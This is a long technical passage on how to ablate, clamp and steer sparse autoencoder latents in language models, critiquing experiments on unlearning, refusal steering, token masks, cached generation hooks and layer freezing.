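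Mean ablation with matched prompts would have been a weak test of the shared latents. If these latents represent the template, their values hardly vary between prompts, so mean ablation would leave them almost unchanged, and accuracy could stay at 100% even if the model needed them. An accuracy of 100% under zero ablation shows that the model can pick the right name without them. In general, a lack of effect is more informative under zero ablation. Mean ablation is less likely to cause general damage, so a large effect is more convincing there.

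Guo and colleagues provide the closest comparison on latents. They studied four language models, each with one SAE, on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They used gradients to estimate how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if a latent were set to zero or to its average over the task's prompts. Both versions kept the SAE's reconstruction error.

Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar numbers of latent-task pairs with almost no estimated effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the counts were 55 of 230 pairs under zero ablation and 57 of 229 under mean ablation. In Gemma 2 9B, they were 146 of 457 and 142 of 456. These totals don't show whether the same latents had large effects under both methods, or whether the effects had the same sign.

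Zero ablation and mean ablation differed in which tokens they edited. In Gemma 2 2B, 67 of the 230 pairs had an estimated effect under zero ablation even though the latent was never active at the last token of the prompt, so zero ablation changed nothing there. Under mean ablation, the program wrote the latent's average onto the last token as well, so no pair was left unedited there. A researcher who wants to trace how information from earlier words reaches the answer would probably prefer zero ablation here, since mean ablation also edits the position that produces the answer.

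Guo and colleagues also split the average effect into two parts. The first is the average edit multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to the latent. The second is a covariance, which arises if the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the output is more sensitive. In Gemma 2 2B, the covariance was the larger part for 34% of pairs under zero ablation and 42% under mean ablation. An increase makes sense because mean ablation brings the average edit closer to zero, which shrinks the first part. But in Gemma 2 9B, the share was 39% under both.

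These are estimates for small changes, and Guo and colleagues report measured effects of ablating single latents only when the latent is set to zero. In those measurements, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. That makes the mean-ablation estimates fairly credible too, but it doesn't replace a measured comparison of the two methods.

Zero and mean ablation make edits of different sizes, but dividing each effect by the size of the edit isn't enough to compare them fairly, because an edit's direction can matter much more than its length. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing one latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Zeroing another made an edit four times as long but raised the probability only to 0.353.

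### Negative values

Some researchers set a latent to a value below zero to suppress a concept. In the code-error experiment by Templeton and colleagues, setting the latent to −5 times its highest activation made the model treat faulty code as correct.

The experiment clamped the latent to −5M, which is a much larger edit than removing it. Where the latent is at its maximum M, zero ablation subtracts M d_i, while the clamp subtracts 6M d_i. Where the latent is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, while the clamp still subtracts 5M d_i. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the reverse of the direction d_i. To find out whether the model needs the latent to detect the bug, a researcher would have to set it to zero on the same code.

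The encoder never produces negative values, so clamping a latent to one does more than remove the latent. In the two-dimensional example, clamping latent 1 to −10 gives (−7, 3.5), whereas zero ablation gives (3, 3.5). If the SAE had another latent with the direction (−1, 0), removing latent 1 and setting that other latent to 10 would also give (−7, 3.5). A change in the output could therefore come from adding the opposite concept, or from an activation unlike those the model normally processes.

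### Negative values in unlearning

Unlearning means removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Farrell and colleagues tested whether intervening on SAE latents could do this in two small Gemma models. They used multiple-choice questions about biology and kept only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. They set a latent to a fixed negative value only where it was active.

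Their case study used the latent for evolution and natural selection on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct answer was A, and the text of that option was also where the latent was most active. The output changed as follows:

| Value of the latent | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
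| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective for unlearning and that negative values are necessary. They support this with the case study, which covers one latent and one question. The probability of the right answer is also an insensitive measure when it is close to 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 would be barely visible on their plot but would cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 100. Zero ablation might have had a partial effect that a plot of log-odds would have shown.

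The error term is unlikely to explain why such a strongly negative value was needed. If the error contained part of the concept, setting the latent to a negative value could cancel that part. But for −18 to cancel it exactly, the error would have to contain the concept at a strength of 18, which is 1.7 times the latent's highest activation on the biology questions. More likely, other latents carry enough information to answer the question, and the strongly negative value overrides them.

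The answer also doesn't look like the result of lost knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge should spread its probability over the four options or default to one position, such as always choosing A. This model put almost all its probability on one wrong option. It stopped choosing the correct answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the options, so it was right less often than the six times expected by chance. Farrell and colleagues distinguish interventions that destroy knowledge from those that replace it with something else, and note that the knowledge is still in the model's weights.

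They then tested whether the latent's direction matters. They still used the original latents to decide where to intervene, but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. This made unlearning much less effective in Gemma 2 2B, so the directions mattered in that model. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked about as well as the real ones. The encoder may have just picked out the biology text, and any large enough push may have disrupted the answer.

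The case study's result is harder to interpret because it used the older model. But Farrell and colleagues also tried other latents that were active on the same question, and only the biology latents changed the answer with few side effects. Some of the other latents had no effect, and others did a lot of damage elsewhere. So the choice of latent mattered for that question, even though random directions worked on the wider set.

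When Farrell and colleagues clamped 10 to 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B, unlearning reached a level similar to that of RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model's weights. The clamp harmed answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. The loss on web text rose little partly because they picked latents that are rarely active on general text and changed them only where they were active. Multiplying each latent by a negative number, which changes it most where it is most active, gave similar unlearning with more side effects.

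*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* later used the same rule, which makes a large edit even when a latent is barely active. With a target of −20, a latent at 0.1 moves by 20.1 units and a latent at 10 moves by 30, while a latent at zero doesn't move. Zero ablation has no such jump, because its edit is only as large as the activation.

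## At which token positions should the intervention act?

A researcher usually has to edit many tokens to change how a model behaves over a whole answer. Editing one token or a few at a time is better for finding where the model carries out a computation. The number of activations changed also depends on the form of the edit. Even when the intervention is set to act at every position, zero ablation may change three activations in a text where addition changes more than a hundred, because zero ablation has no effect where the latent is already zero.

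The position mask is the rule that decides which tokens the program edits. These are the usual options:

| Mask | Can it change the first token of the answer? |
|---|---|
| Every position | Yes |
| Prompt only | Yes |
| Last prompt token only | Yes |
| Generated tokens only | No |
| Tokens where the latent is active | Only if the latent is active in the prompt |
| Tokens picked by another rule, such as a random draw | Only if the rule picks a prompt token |

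The model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so an intervention that edits only generated tokens cannot change that first token. This is a problem for a researcher who wants the model to refuse a request, since refusals often start with the first word.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token from its residual stream vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If a program edits a token's vector at layer 12, the token's keys and values change from layer 13 onward, and attention heads can use the changed versions when processing every later token.

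Editing one token can have a large effect on later tokens, but only if they attend to it strongly. Suppose an edit raises one entry of a token's value vector by 10. If a head spreads its attention equally over 100 tokens, editing one of them raises that entry in the head's weighted average of the values by 0.1, and editing all of them raises it by 10. If the head puts 90% of its attention on a single token, editing that token alone raises the entry by 9.

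An edit can also act through the generated text. If it makes the model write a different word, that word becomes part of the input to every layer, including those below the edit.

### Hooks and cached generation

Programs usually make these edits with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs and can change that layer's output. Most also cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

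For a 20-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the first pass through the model processes all 20 prompt tokens. Each of the next 99 passes processes only the newest token. The model never processes the last token of the answer, so there are 119 positions to edit. Without a cache, each pass processes the whole text again, and the same hook can do something quite different:

| Code in the hook | Edited with a cache | Edited without a cache |
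|---|---|---|
| Edit every position in the pass | All 119 positions | All 119 positions |
| Edit the last position in the pass | The last prompt token and 99 answer tokens | Only the newest token in each pass |
| Edit only if the pass has several positions | The 20 prompt tokens | All 119 positions |
| Skip index 0 in the pass | 19 prompt tokens and no answer tokens | All positions except the first |

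If a hook edits only the last position, its edits accumulate over the answer only when generation uses a key-value cache, which keeps the edited tokens' keys and values in memory. Without a cache, the next pass recomputes those tokens without their edits.

There are good reasons to leave the first token of a text alone, but the program should count positions from the start of the text, not the start of the pass. It is easy to skip index 0 of every pass by mistake. When a cached pass contains only one token, index 0 is the newest token, so this mistake makes the code skip the whole answer.

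A hook also misses the prompt if the program attaches it after the first forward pass, and it can miss the prompt if the software reuses the cache from an earlier request with the same prompt. Cache reuse can also contaminate the baseline if the unedited run uses keys and values cached from an edited run.

One check is to record how many positions the hook edits in each pass. With a cache and an every-position mask, the count should be 20 in the first pass and 1 in each of the other 99. If the program always picks the most probable token, turning the cache off should also leave the text unchanged, apart from differences caused by rounding.

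### What "every position" means for different edits

Suppose the latent is active on three of the 119 positions, with values of 2, 5 and 8. The next table shows what each edit does when applied at every position. The total adds up how far the edit moves the activation at each position, assuming the decoder direction has length 1 and the text stays the same.

| Edit | Positions changed | Total distance |
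|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 3 | 15 |
| Scaling by 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Clamping to 10, only where active | 3 | 15 |
| Clamping to 10 | 119 | 1,175 |
| Addition of 10 | 119 | 1,190 |

Zero ablation and scaling are conditional edits, because they act only at positions where the latent is active. Ordinary clamping acts at every position, both here and in Templeton and colleagues' work. Here it moves the activations almost 80 times as far in total as zero ablation does.

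Ablation changes nothing at token positions where the latent is inactive, which is one reason it often does less damage than steering. A benchmark of unrelated questions may show no side effects of ablation because the latent never activates on them. To test for side effects, a researcher needs harmless texts that do activate the latent.

### Conditional clamping in practice

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tests a conditional clamp for unlearning. It uses questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, to identify the unwanted concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The paper reports that the clamp made the model worse at answering harmful questions but preserved its performance on harmless ones.

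How well a conditional clamp works depends on how well the encoder detects the concept. If a latent is wrongly active on 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of at least one unwanted edit. At 1%, the chance is 87%. These errors matter more for a strong clamp than for zero ablation, because the clamp makes a large edit even when the activation is weak. If the latent is inactive on a harmful text, neither method has any effect.

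A conditional edit can't start a behaviour if its only trigger is the latent for that behaviour. A refusal latent, for example, may become active only once the model has begun to refuse, when there is little need to amplify it. To steer the whole answer towards refusal, the edit needs a different trigger, such as a latent that activates on dangerous requests in the prompt.

Such a trigger could be useful because steering towards refusal can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien found that it badly damaged factual recall and reasoning in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and suggested conditional steering as one possible remedy. This would spare harmless prompts that don't set off the trigger, but answers to prompts that do could still get worse.

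### First tokens and chat templates

The first token of a text can attend only to itself. In many models it is always the same special token, so its activation is identical in every text. It also often has the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, and later tokens tend to attend to it strongly. Some SAE training code leaves this token out, so the resulting SAE never learns to reconstruct it.

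Keeping the error term solves only part of the problem, because the encoder still computes the latent's value from an activation that may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Suppose ordinary activations have length 100 and the first token's activation has length 3,000. If the latent's encoder vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the first token's activation, the latent's value there is 150 before the offset is added, compared with 50 for an ordinary token with a similarity of 0.5. Zero ablation could then make its largest edit at the first token, even if that token has nothing to do with the concept.

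Addition, by contrast, probably has very little effect at the first token. Adding a vector of length 10 changes an ordinary activation by 10% of its length but the first token's activation by only 0.3%. The relative size of the change matters because later layers rescale each activation before they use it.

Guo and colleagues leave the first position out of their ablations, which is a sensible default. Anyone who includes it should check the reconstruction error and the latent's value at that position separately, because an average over all tokens could hide a very large error on a single token.

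Chat templates cause a similar problem. Chat prompts contain special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and an SAE trained on web text may never have processed these tokens. The last prompt token is usually part of the template, so a mask that selects only that token may apply the SAE where it is least reliable.

Latents may be hard to interpret at the end of a prompt. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for latents that represent instructions such as "write in lower case" by finding the most active ones at the last prompt token. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the most active latents included some labelled as responding to API requests and health terminology, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. Xie therefore discarded latents that were highly active in both cases. This filter is reasonable,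 but it doesn't show that the labels of the remaining latents are right.

### Steering fewer tokens

Steering every token may be unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random subset of tokens, choosing independently at each position whether to intervene. They combined the decoder directions of several latents into one unit vector and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They aimed either to make continuations less toxic or to make them express fear or sadness.

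On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. Steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect on both emotions. In Gemma's toxicity test, both repetition and perplexity rose with the share of tokens steered. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and higher values usually mean less fluent text.)

The experiment kept the strength at each token fixed, so halving the number of steered tokens also roughly halved the total dose. The 95% result could mean that steering only some tokens is enough, or that the original dose was about twice what was needed. Steering every token at half strength would help separate these explanations. The best strength also tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, as we would expect if the total dose matters.

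The study also tried steering a block of up to 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the text, with one random draw deciding whether to steer the whole block. This worked less well than spreading the edits out, even though early tokens can strongly influence later ones. For fear on Llama, scattered steering with 50% probability had about twice the effect of steering the 32-token block with the same probability.

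The two methods in this comparison have equal probabilities but edit different numbers of tokens. In a text of 120 tokens, scattered steering edits about 60, while the block method edits an average of 16, because it edits 32 tokens in half the texts and none in the other half. The result therefore doesn't show that early tokens are a bad place to steer.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) steers diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so an edit can affect earlier words as well as later ones. The paper also varies the dose, by steering all positions, only those still masked, or only the few where the latent is most active.

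These masks differ greatly in the number of edits they make. Suppose the model fills in a 30-token answer one token per step. Steering every answer position at each step makes 900 edits. Steering only the positions that are still masked makes 465, because there is one fewer at each step. Steering the five most active positions makes 150 edits, and steering the 15 most active makes 450.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last of these masks with a latent for audio equipment. With five positions, a story that begins "Once upon a time" mentions audio, sound and volume. With 15, it also mentions surround audio, channels and speakers. They give only this one example, without scores, and the larger mask makes three times as many edits. Their main results don't isolate the effect of the mask either, because they steer all positions in one model and only masked positions in another.

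### Steering the same number of tokens

In a later study, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) held the share of steered tokens fixed and compared several rules for choosing which tokens to steer, using the same models, emotions and toxicity task. They tuned each rule's threshold or probability on separate prompts until the rule steered the intended share of tokens, and the shares on the test prompts stayed close to that target.

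Their simplest new rule measures each activation's component along the steering direction and steers the tokens furthest from the desired behaviour. They compared it with steering random tokens and with steering the tokens at which the model is most uncertain about the next one. They also tried steering the tokens that the SAE reconstructs best.

A second new rule also takes recent tokens into account. It computes how far each token falls short of a target and keeps a running average of these shortfalls over roughly the last five tokens. The probability of steering the next token rises with both:

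p_t = p_0 + 1.0 × (current shortfall) + 0.2 × (average shortfall)

The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. In principle, the running average makes the program steer more when the text drifts away from the target for several tokens in a row, but with these settings the effect is modest. A persistent shortfall raises the probability about 17% more than a shortfall of the same size that alternates with an equal overshoot.

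Both new rules shifted behaviour more than the other rules did in all six combinations of model and task. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, they shifted it two to three times as much as random selection did. The gap closed as the share grew, because the rules then pick mostly the same tokens.

They also damaged fluency less. The next table gives perplexity for Gemma 2 2B on ordinary instructions while the program steered the model away from toxicity. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered.

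| Selection rule | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Most uncertain | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Furthest from the target | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Furthest, with recent tokens | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

The two new rules differ by at most 1.3 points, less than the reported standard deviations. The evidence here is much better for choosing tokens by their activations than for remembering recent ones.

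This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying only the positions, but the edits may still have differed in size. After adding the steering direction, the program limits the activation's component along that direction to between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the strength was −35 for reducing toxicity and 30 for the emotions. Taken literally, and ignoring a further step that restores the activation's original length, the limit has these effects:

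| Component before the edit | Change when reducing toxicity | Change when adding an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | +30 |
| 20 | −20 | +20 |
| 35 | −35 | +5 |

The rule that picks the tokens furthest from the target selects those with high components when reducing toxicity and those with low components when adding an emotion. In both cases, the limit allows the largest change at these tokens, so some of the rule's advantage may come from making a larger total change. That can't easily explain the better fluency, because larger edits would normally make the text less fluent. Repeating the comparison without the limit, or matching the total distance moved as well as the number of tokens, would show how much the positions themselves matter.

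### Can an early edit be enough?

Some behaviours may need steering only at the start of an answer. Xie tested this on school mathematics problems by reducing the strength at each step of generation:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, α is the starting strength, and ω and k control how fast it falls. In one of the best settings for Gemma 2 9B, with α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first step, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth.

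The strengths add up to about 647 over the answer, and the first step accounts for 62% of that. Constant steering at 400 would add up to 40,000 over 100 steps. If the hook edits every position in a pass, the first step also steers every prompt token, which concentrates the steering even more at the start.

Gemma 2 2B just repeated "Since Since Since" when steered at a constant strength of 600, but wrote complete solutions when the strength decayed. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems for which the correct number appeared anywhere in the output.

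| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| One latent, decaying strength | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4 ("Since") | 51.6 ("to") |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

Steering did almost exactly as well as adding a single word. The simplest explanation is that the strong early edit makes the model write that word, and the word then leads it into a step-by-step solution. The later, weaker edits may contribute nothing. Steering only the first step would test this.

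In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) reached a different conclusion about how long an edit lasts. Using 200 texts and four positions, Morise edited one token at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how closely the latents' firing rates matched those in a target set of questions. The edit changed this match at the same token in layers 20 to 31, but appeared to have little effect on the next token. Morise therefore recommends repeating the edit throughout generation.

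However, the next-token measurement covered only layer 16, where attention could not have carried the edit to the next token. The edit changes the output of layer 16, so only attention heads in later layers read the edited activations. If the text stays fixed, the edit does not change the next token's activation at layer 16. The measurement did show a response, but Morise attributes it to the method, which pools four tokens, including the edited one.

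In a second version, the token the model chose under the edit replaced the prepared one. This could have changed the next activation at layer 16, but the results were very similar. On average, a different word therefore had little effect on the pooled firing rates, though Xie's results show that the right word can still have a large effect on the answer.

To find out how much an edit carries over through attention, a researcher would have to measure the next token at layers 20 to 31 and exclude the edited token from the average. The experiment doesn't show that a single edit fades after one token, but until someone makes that measurement, Morise's advice to repeat the edit is reasonable for a behaviour that should last.

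### A different latent at each token

An intervention can also steer every generated token but switch which latent it steers from token to token. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to do this in Gemma 2 2B. At each token, the network reads the residual stream at one layer and picks one latent to amplify. The training reward depends on the task and can be based, for example, on whether the final answer is correct.

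On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy rose from 52.06% to 55.37%. Most of this improvement came from answering in the right format. In a separate run, restricting the unsteered model to the letters A, B, C and D gave 55.19%, and the learned steering gave 55.55%, 0.36 points more.

A comparison with random latents helps show whether the learned choice matters. On social bias questions that don't give enough information to answer, accuracy was 60.17% without steering, 58.36% with random latents and 65.86% with the learned choice. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the corresponding scores were 41.46%, 45.35% and 49.12%, so random latents achieved about half the gain. The refusal result also depends on the classifier that provided the training reward.

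Cho and colleagues also tried varying the steering strength from token to token. On mathematics problems, this gave scores of 40–41%, compared with 55.65% at constant strength. They suggest this is because the network had learned to choose latents for one fixed strength. But another comparison in the paper implies an unsteered score of 41.32% on the same benchmark, well below the 54.62% in the main results. The low scores with varying strength may therefore come partly from a different test setup.

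None of these comparisons shows which positions to edit, because the program steers every generated token in each case.

### Matching the mask to the question

A local mask is best for finding out where a computation happens. Suppose a model completes "The teachers near the door" with "are", and a latent for plural subjects is active at both "teachers" and "door". A researcher can ablate the latent at each word separately. Ablation at "teachers" might affect the prediction only in an early layer, and ablation at "door" only in a later one. In that case, attention heads have probably copied the information from "teachers" to "door" between the two layers.

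The mask should select tokens by their role in the sentence, not their index, since "the teachers" may start at a different position in another prompt. If ablating the latent at one word has no effect, the model may still use the latent, because the same information may be available at another word. The researcher should therefore also ablate it at both words together.

To test whether a model's output depends on a latent anywhere in a text, it makes sense to set the latent to zero wherever it is active. To test whether the latent matters while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer, separate runs can edit the latent only at prompt tokens or only at answer tokens. If editing it only at prompt tokens changes the tone of the whole answer, the tone may come from the prompt's stored keys and values, or the model may be continuing the style of its own first sentence. Running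 the model with and without the edit on the same fixed answer text distinguishes these explanations, because any remaining difference in next-token probabilities must come from the stored keys and values.

For behaviour that should last, such as a persona or a less toxic style, a broad mask is a good starting point. The researcher can then steer fewer tokens and check whether the behaviour persists to the end of a long answer. An average over the whole answer could hide the fact that a strong effect in the first sentence disappears later.

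## Should other layers be held fixed or left free to respond?

Later layers should stay free in a test of how the model behaves after an edit. Holding some of them at their original values helps show how the edit reaches the output. The two methods can give opposite results, because a later layer that is free to respond may make up for the loss from an ablation and make the ablation look harmless.

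The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when everything after the edit recomputes. The direct effect, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues define it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), is the change that remains when every other component keeps its value from the untouched run. For a latent at the last token, the direct effect on the score of a possible next token is

(c − f_i)(d_i · u) / s

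Here u is the direction that raises that token's score, and s is the scale of the model's final normalisation, held at its original value. A latent on an earlier word has no direct effect on the next token, because only attention heads can carry its contribution to the last position.

Many experiments freeze only part of the model:

| Held at its original value | What the edit can still do |
|---|---|
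| Nothing | Act by every route (total effect) |
| Attention patterns | Reach other tokens, but not change where heads attend |
| Chosen later latents or MLP outputs | Act by routes that avoid them |
| Every other component | Only add directly to the output scores (direct effect) |

### A chain of two latents

Suppose latent A has the value 4 in an early layer, and latent B is in a later layer. The table shows how setting A to zero affects a score for three versions of B.

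| Latent B | Score | Untouched | A zeroed, B free | A zeroed, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: 4 if A is below 1, otherwise 0 | A + B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Counterweight: half of A | A − B | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Relay: equal to A | B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Freezing B reveals the harm from ablating A if B is a backup, but hides it if B is a relay, because A then affects the score only through B.

Freezing a latent means clamping it at each token to its value in the untouched run. This blocks only the intervention's effects that pass through that latent. Other latents in the same layer can still respond, and so can the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

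### How later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's top answer in response, and late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so an ablation that directly removed 10 points would lower the final score by only about 3. Later layers may respond differently when only a single latent is ablated.

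Some compensation comes from normalisation alone. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the output. For example, removing the first entry of (3, 4) shortens the vector from 5 to 4, so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1 after division by the length. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, on the tokens where an attention head's direct effect is largest, this rescaling offsets about 30% of that effect on average. The paper counts a case as zero if rescaling made the damage worse. Removing one weak latent barely changes the length, but a strong clamp can lengthen the vector enough to shrink everything else after normalisation.

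Later components may also have been opposing the signal before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, then measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer.

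For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed roughly linearly with step size. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, although this ratio partly reflects how the researchers chose the directions. Lines fitted to the contributions at three step sizes predicted those at two intermediate sizes with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

A partial ablation can therefore help identify the kind of compensation. In the toy example, halving A leaves the backup at zero but halves the counterweight. Most of the directions Ahmad and colleagues tested behaved like the counterweight. Freezing a counterweight while ablating A leaves it opposing a signal that is no longer there, so the score in the table falls to −2. The frozen run measures what A itself contributes, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without A.

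A model can also compensate through the text it generates. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for the smaller models. Zeroing 26 latents associated with self-correction reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random latents didn't reduce it.

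Freezing later layers at each step would not fully isolate this kind of recovery, because much of the trigger is in the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases.

### Latents that write to several layers

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and at each later layer. The paper uses these latents to graph how a model reaches its answer to a prompt, then tests the graphs by editing latents in the original model. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* supports both steps.

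Adding all of a latent's decoder directions during an ordinary run can count its effect twice. Suppose a latent writes 2 units at layer 2 and 2 at layer 3, where the layer 3 units represent the MLP's response to the layer 2 units. Adding 2 units at layer 2 already causes the layer 3 MLP to write 2 more. Adding the latent's layer 3 contribution as well brings the total to 6 instead of 4.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

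1. Run the model normally and store its MLP outputs, attention patterns and latent activations.
2. Choose a new value c for latent i and a range of layers to edit.
3. At each layer ℓ in the range, add (c − f_i) d_i^ℓ to the stored MLP output, where d_i^ℓ is the latent's decoder direction for that layer.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the model forward from the last layer of the range, keeping the attention patterns from the first run.
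5. Compare later latents and the output with those of the first run.

In the example, layers 2 and 3 now contribute exactly 2 units each. However, the edit can't have indirect effects through MLPs inside the range. One of the paper's prompts asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The latents for "Analytics" act mainly through latents in layer 13 and above that promote "DAG" or parts of it. If the range extends past layer 13, it freezes part of this route, so the measured effect should shrink. But a shorter range leaves out more of the latent's own later contributions.

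For each group of latents in this example, Ameisen and colleagues ended the range at whichever layer suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to test whether a route exists, but the effect sizes are close to the largest the method can produce. Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the latents inside the range, so it includes knock-on effects, but errors can build up as the program repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

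Freezing attention patterns makes the direct effects between latents linear, so the graph can predict them. Freezing them also hides any effect that depends on where a head attends. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the token "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found latents that seem to mark the correct option, and suspect that they steer attention towards it. Ablating these latents with attention frozen would miss any such effect.

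### How well the predictions hold up

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, editing the layer where each latent reads and the next two. The predicted influence on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change. This comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts an increase or a decrease.

Some of the agreement also comes from the method. If latent A directly raises latent B, the fixed weights almost guarantee that effect when attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if B then raises latent C, the change in C is a more informative test.

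They also made the same edits in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 whatever the lengths of the two changes, so most of the mismatch there is in direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about distant layers are much less reliable.

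The edits also often had to be stronger than an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues usually set latents to the opposite of their original value. One latent that promotes an "A" in the acronym had only a minor effect when set to −1 times its original value, but they saw an effect at −5 times. They suspect constrained patching captures only part of each mechanism. As with other negative clamps, a result at −5 times doesn't measure how much the latent normally contributes.

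### Why edits at several layers overlap

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the next layer still contains much of what an SAE encodes at the current one. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one SAE on activations from all layers and found latents that were active at several of them. Activations at adjacent layers were also more similar in larger models.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matched latents in Gemma 2 2B to those with the most similar decoder directions at the previous layer. After layer 18, few latents appeared to be new. Removing the closest match switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 with decoder directions from an SAE trained on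 layer 50 because this gave better results.

The consequences depend on the form of the edit. Suppose two layers each have a latent with the same unit-length decoder direction. Both latents have the value 4 because the signal reaches the second layer unchanged, and the second layer's encoder reads any change in the signal exactly. The table shows the final strength of the signal after a program edits both layers.

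| Edit at both layers | Final strength |
|---|---|
| Add 6 | 16 |
| Clamp to 10, using current values | 10 |
| Clamp to 10, using values from the untouched run | 16 |
| Set to zero, using current values | 0 |
| Set to zero, using values from the untouched run | −4 |

Suppose a program clamps latents that represent the same signal at two layers. If it reads each latent's current value, the second clamp changes nothing, because the first has already moved the signal to the target. If it uses values stored from the untouched run, it makes the same change twice, and an intended ablation reverses the signal instead of removing it. Real encoders don't measure changes exactly, so actual results usually only approximate these two cases.

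### Separating new information from old

*ReSAE* tries to reduce this overlap during training. For each pair of successive selected layers, it fits a linear map with an offset that predicts the later activation from the earlier one:

h_later ≈ A h_earlier + k

It then trains the later SAE only on what this prediction misses. To reconstruct the later activation, the program applies the map A to the earlier reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output. An edit at the earlier layer therefore carries over to the later layer through A.

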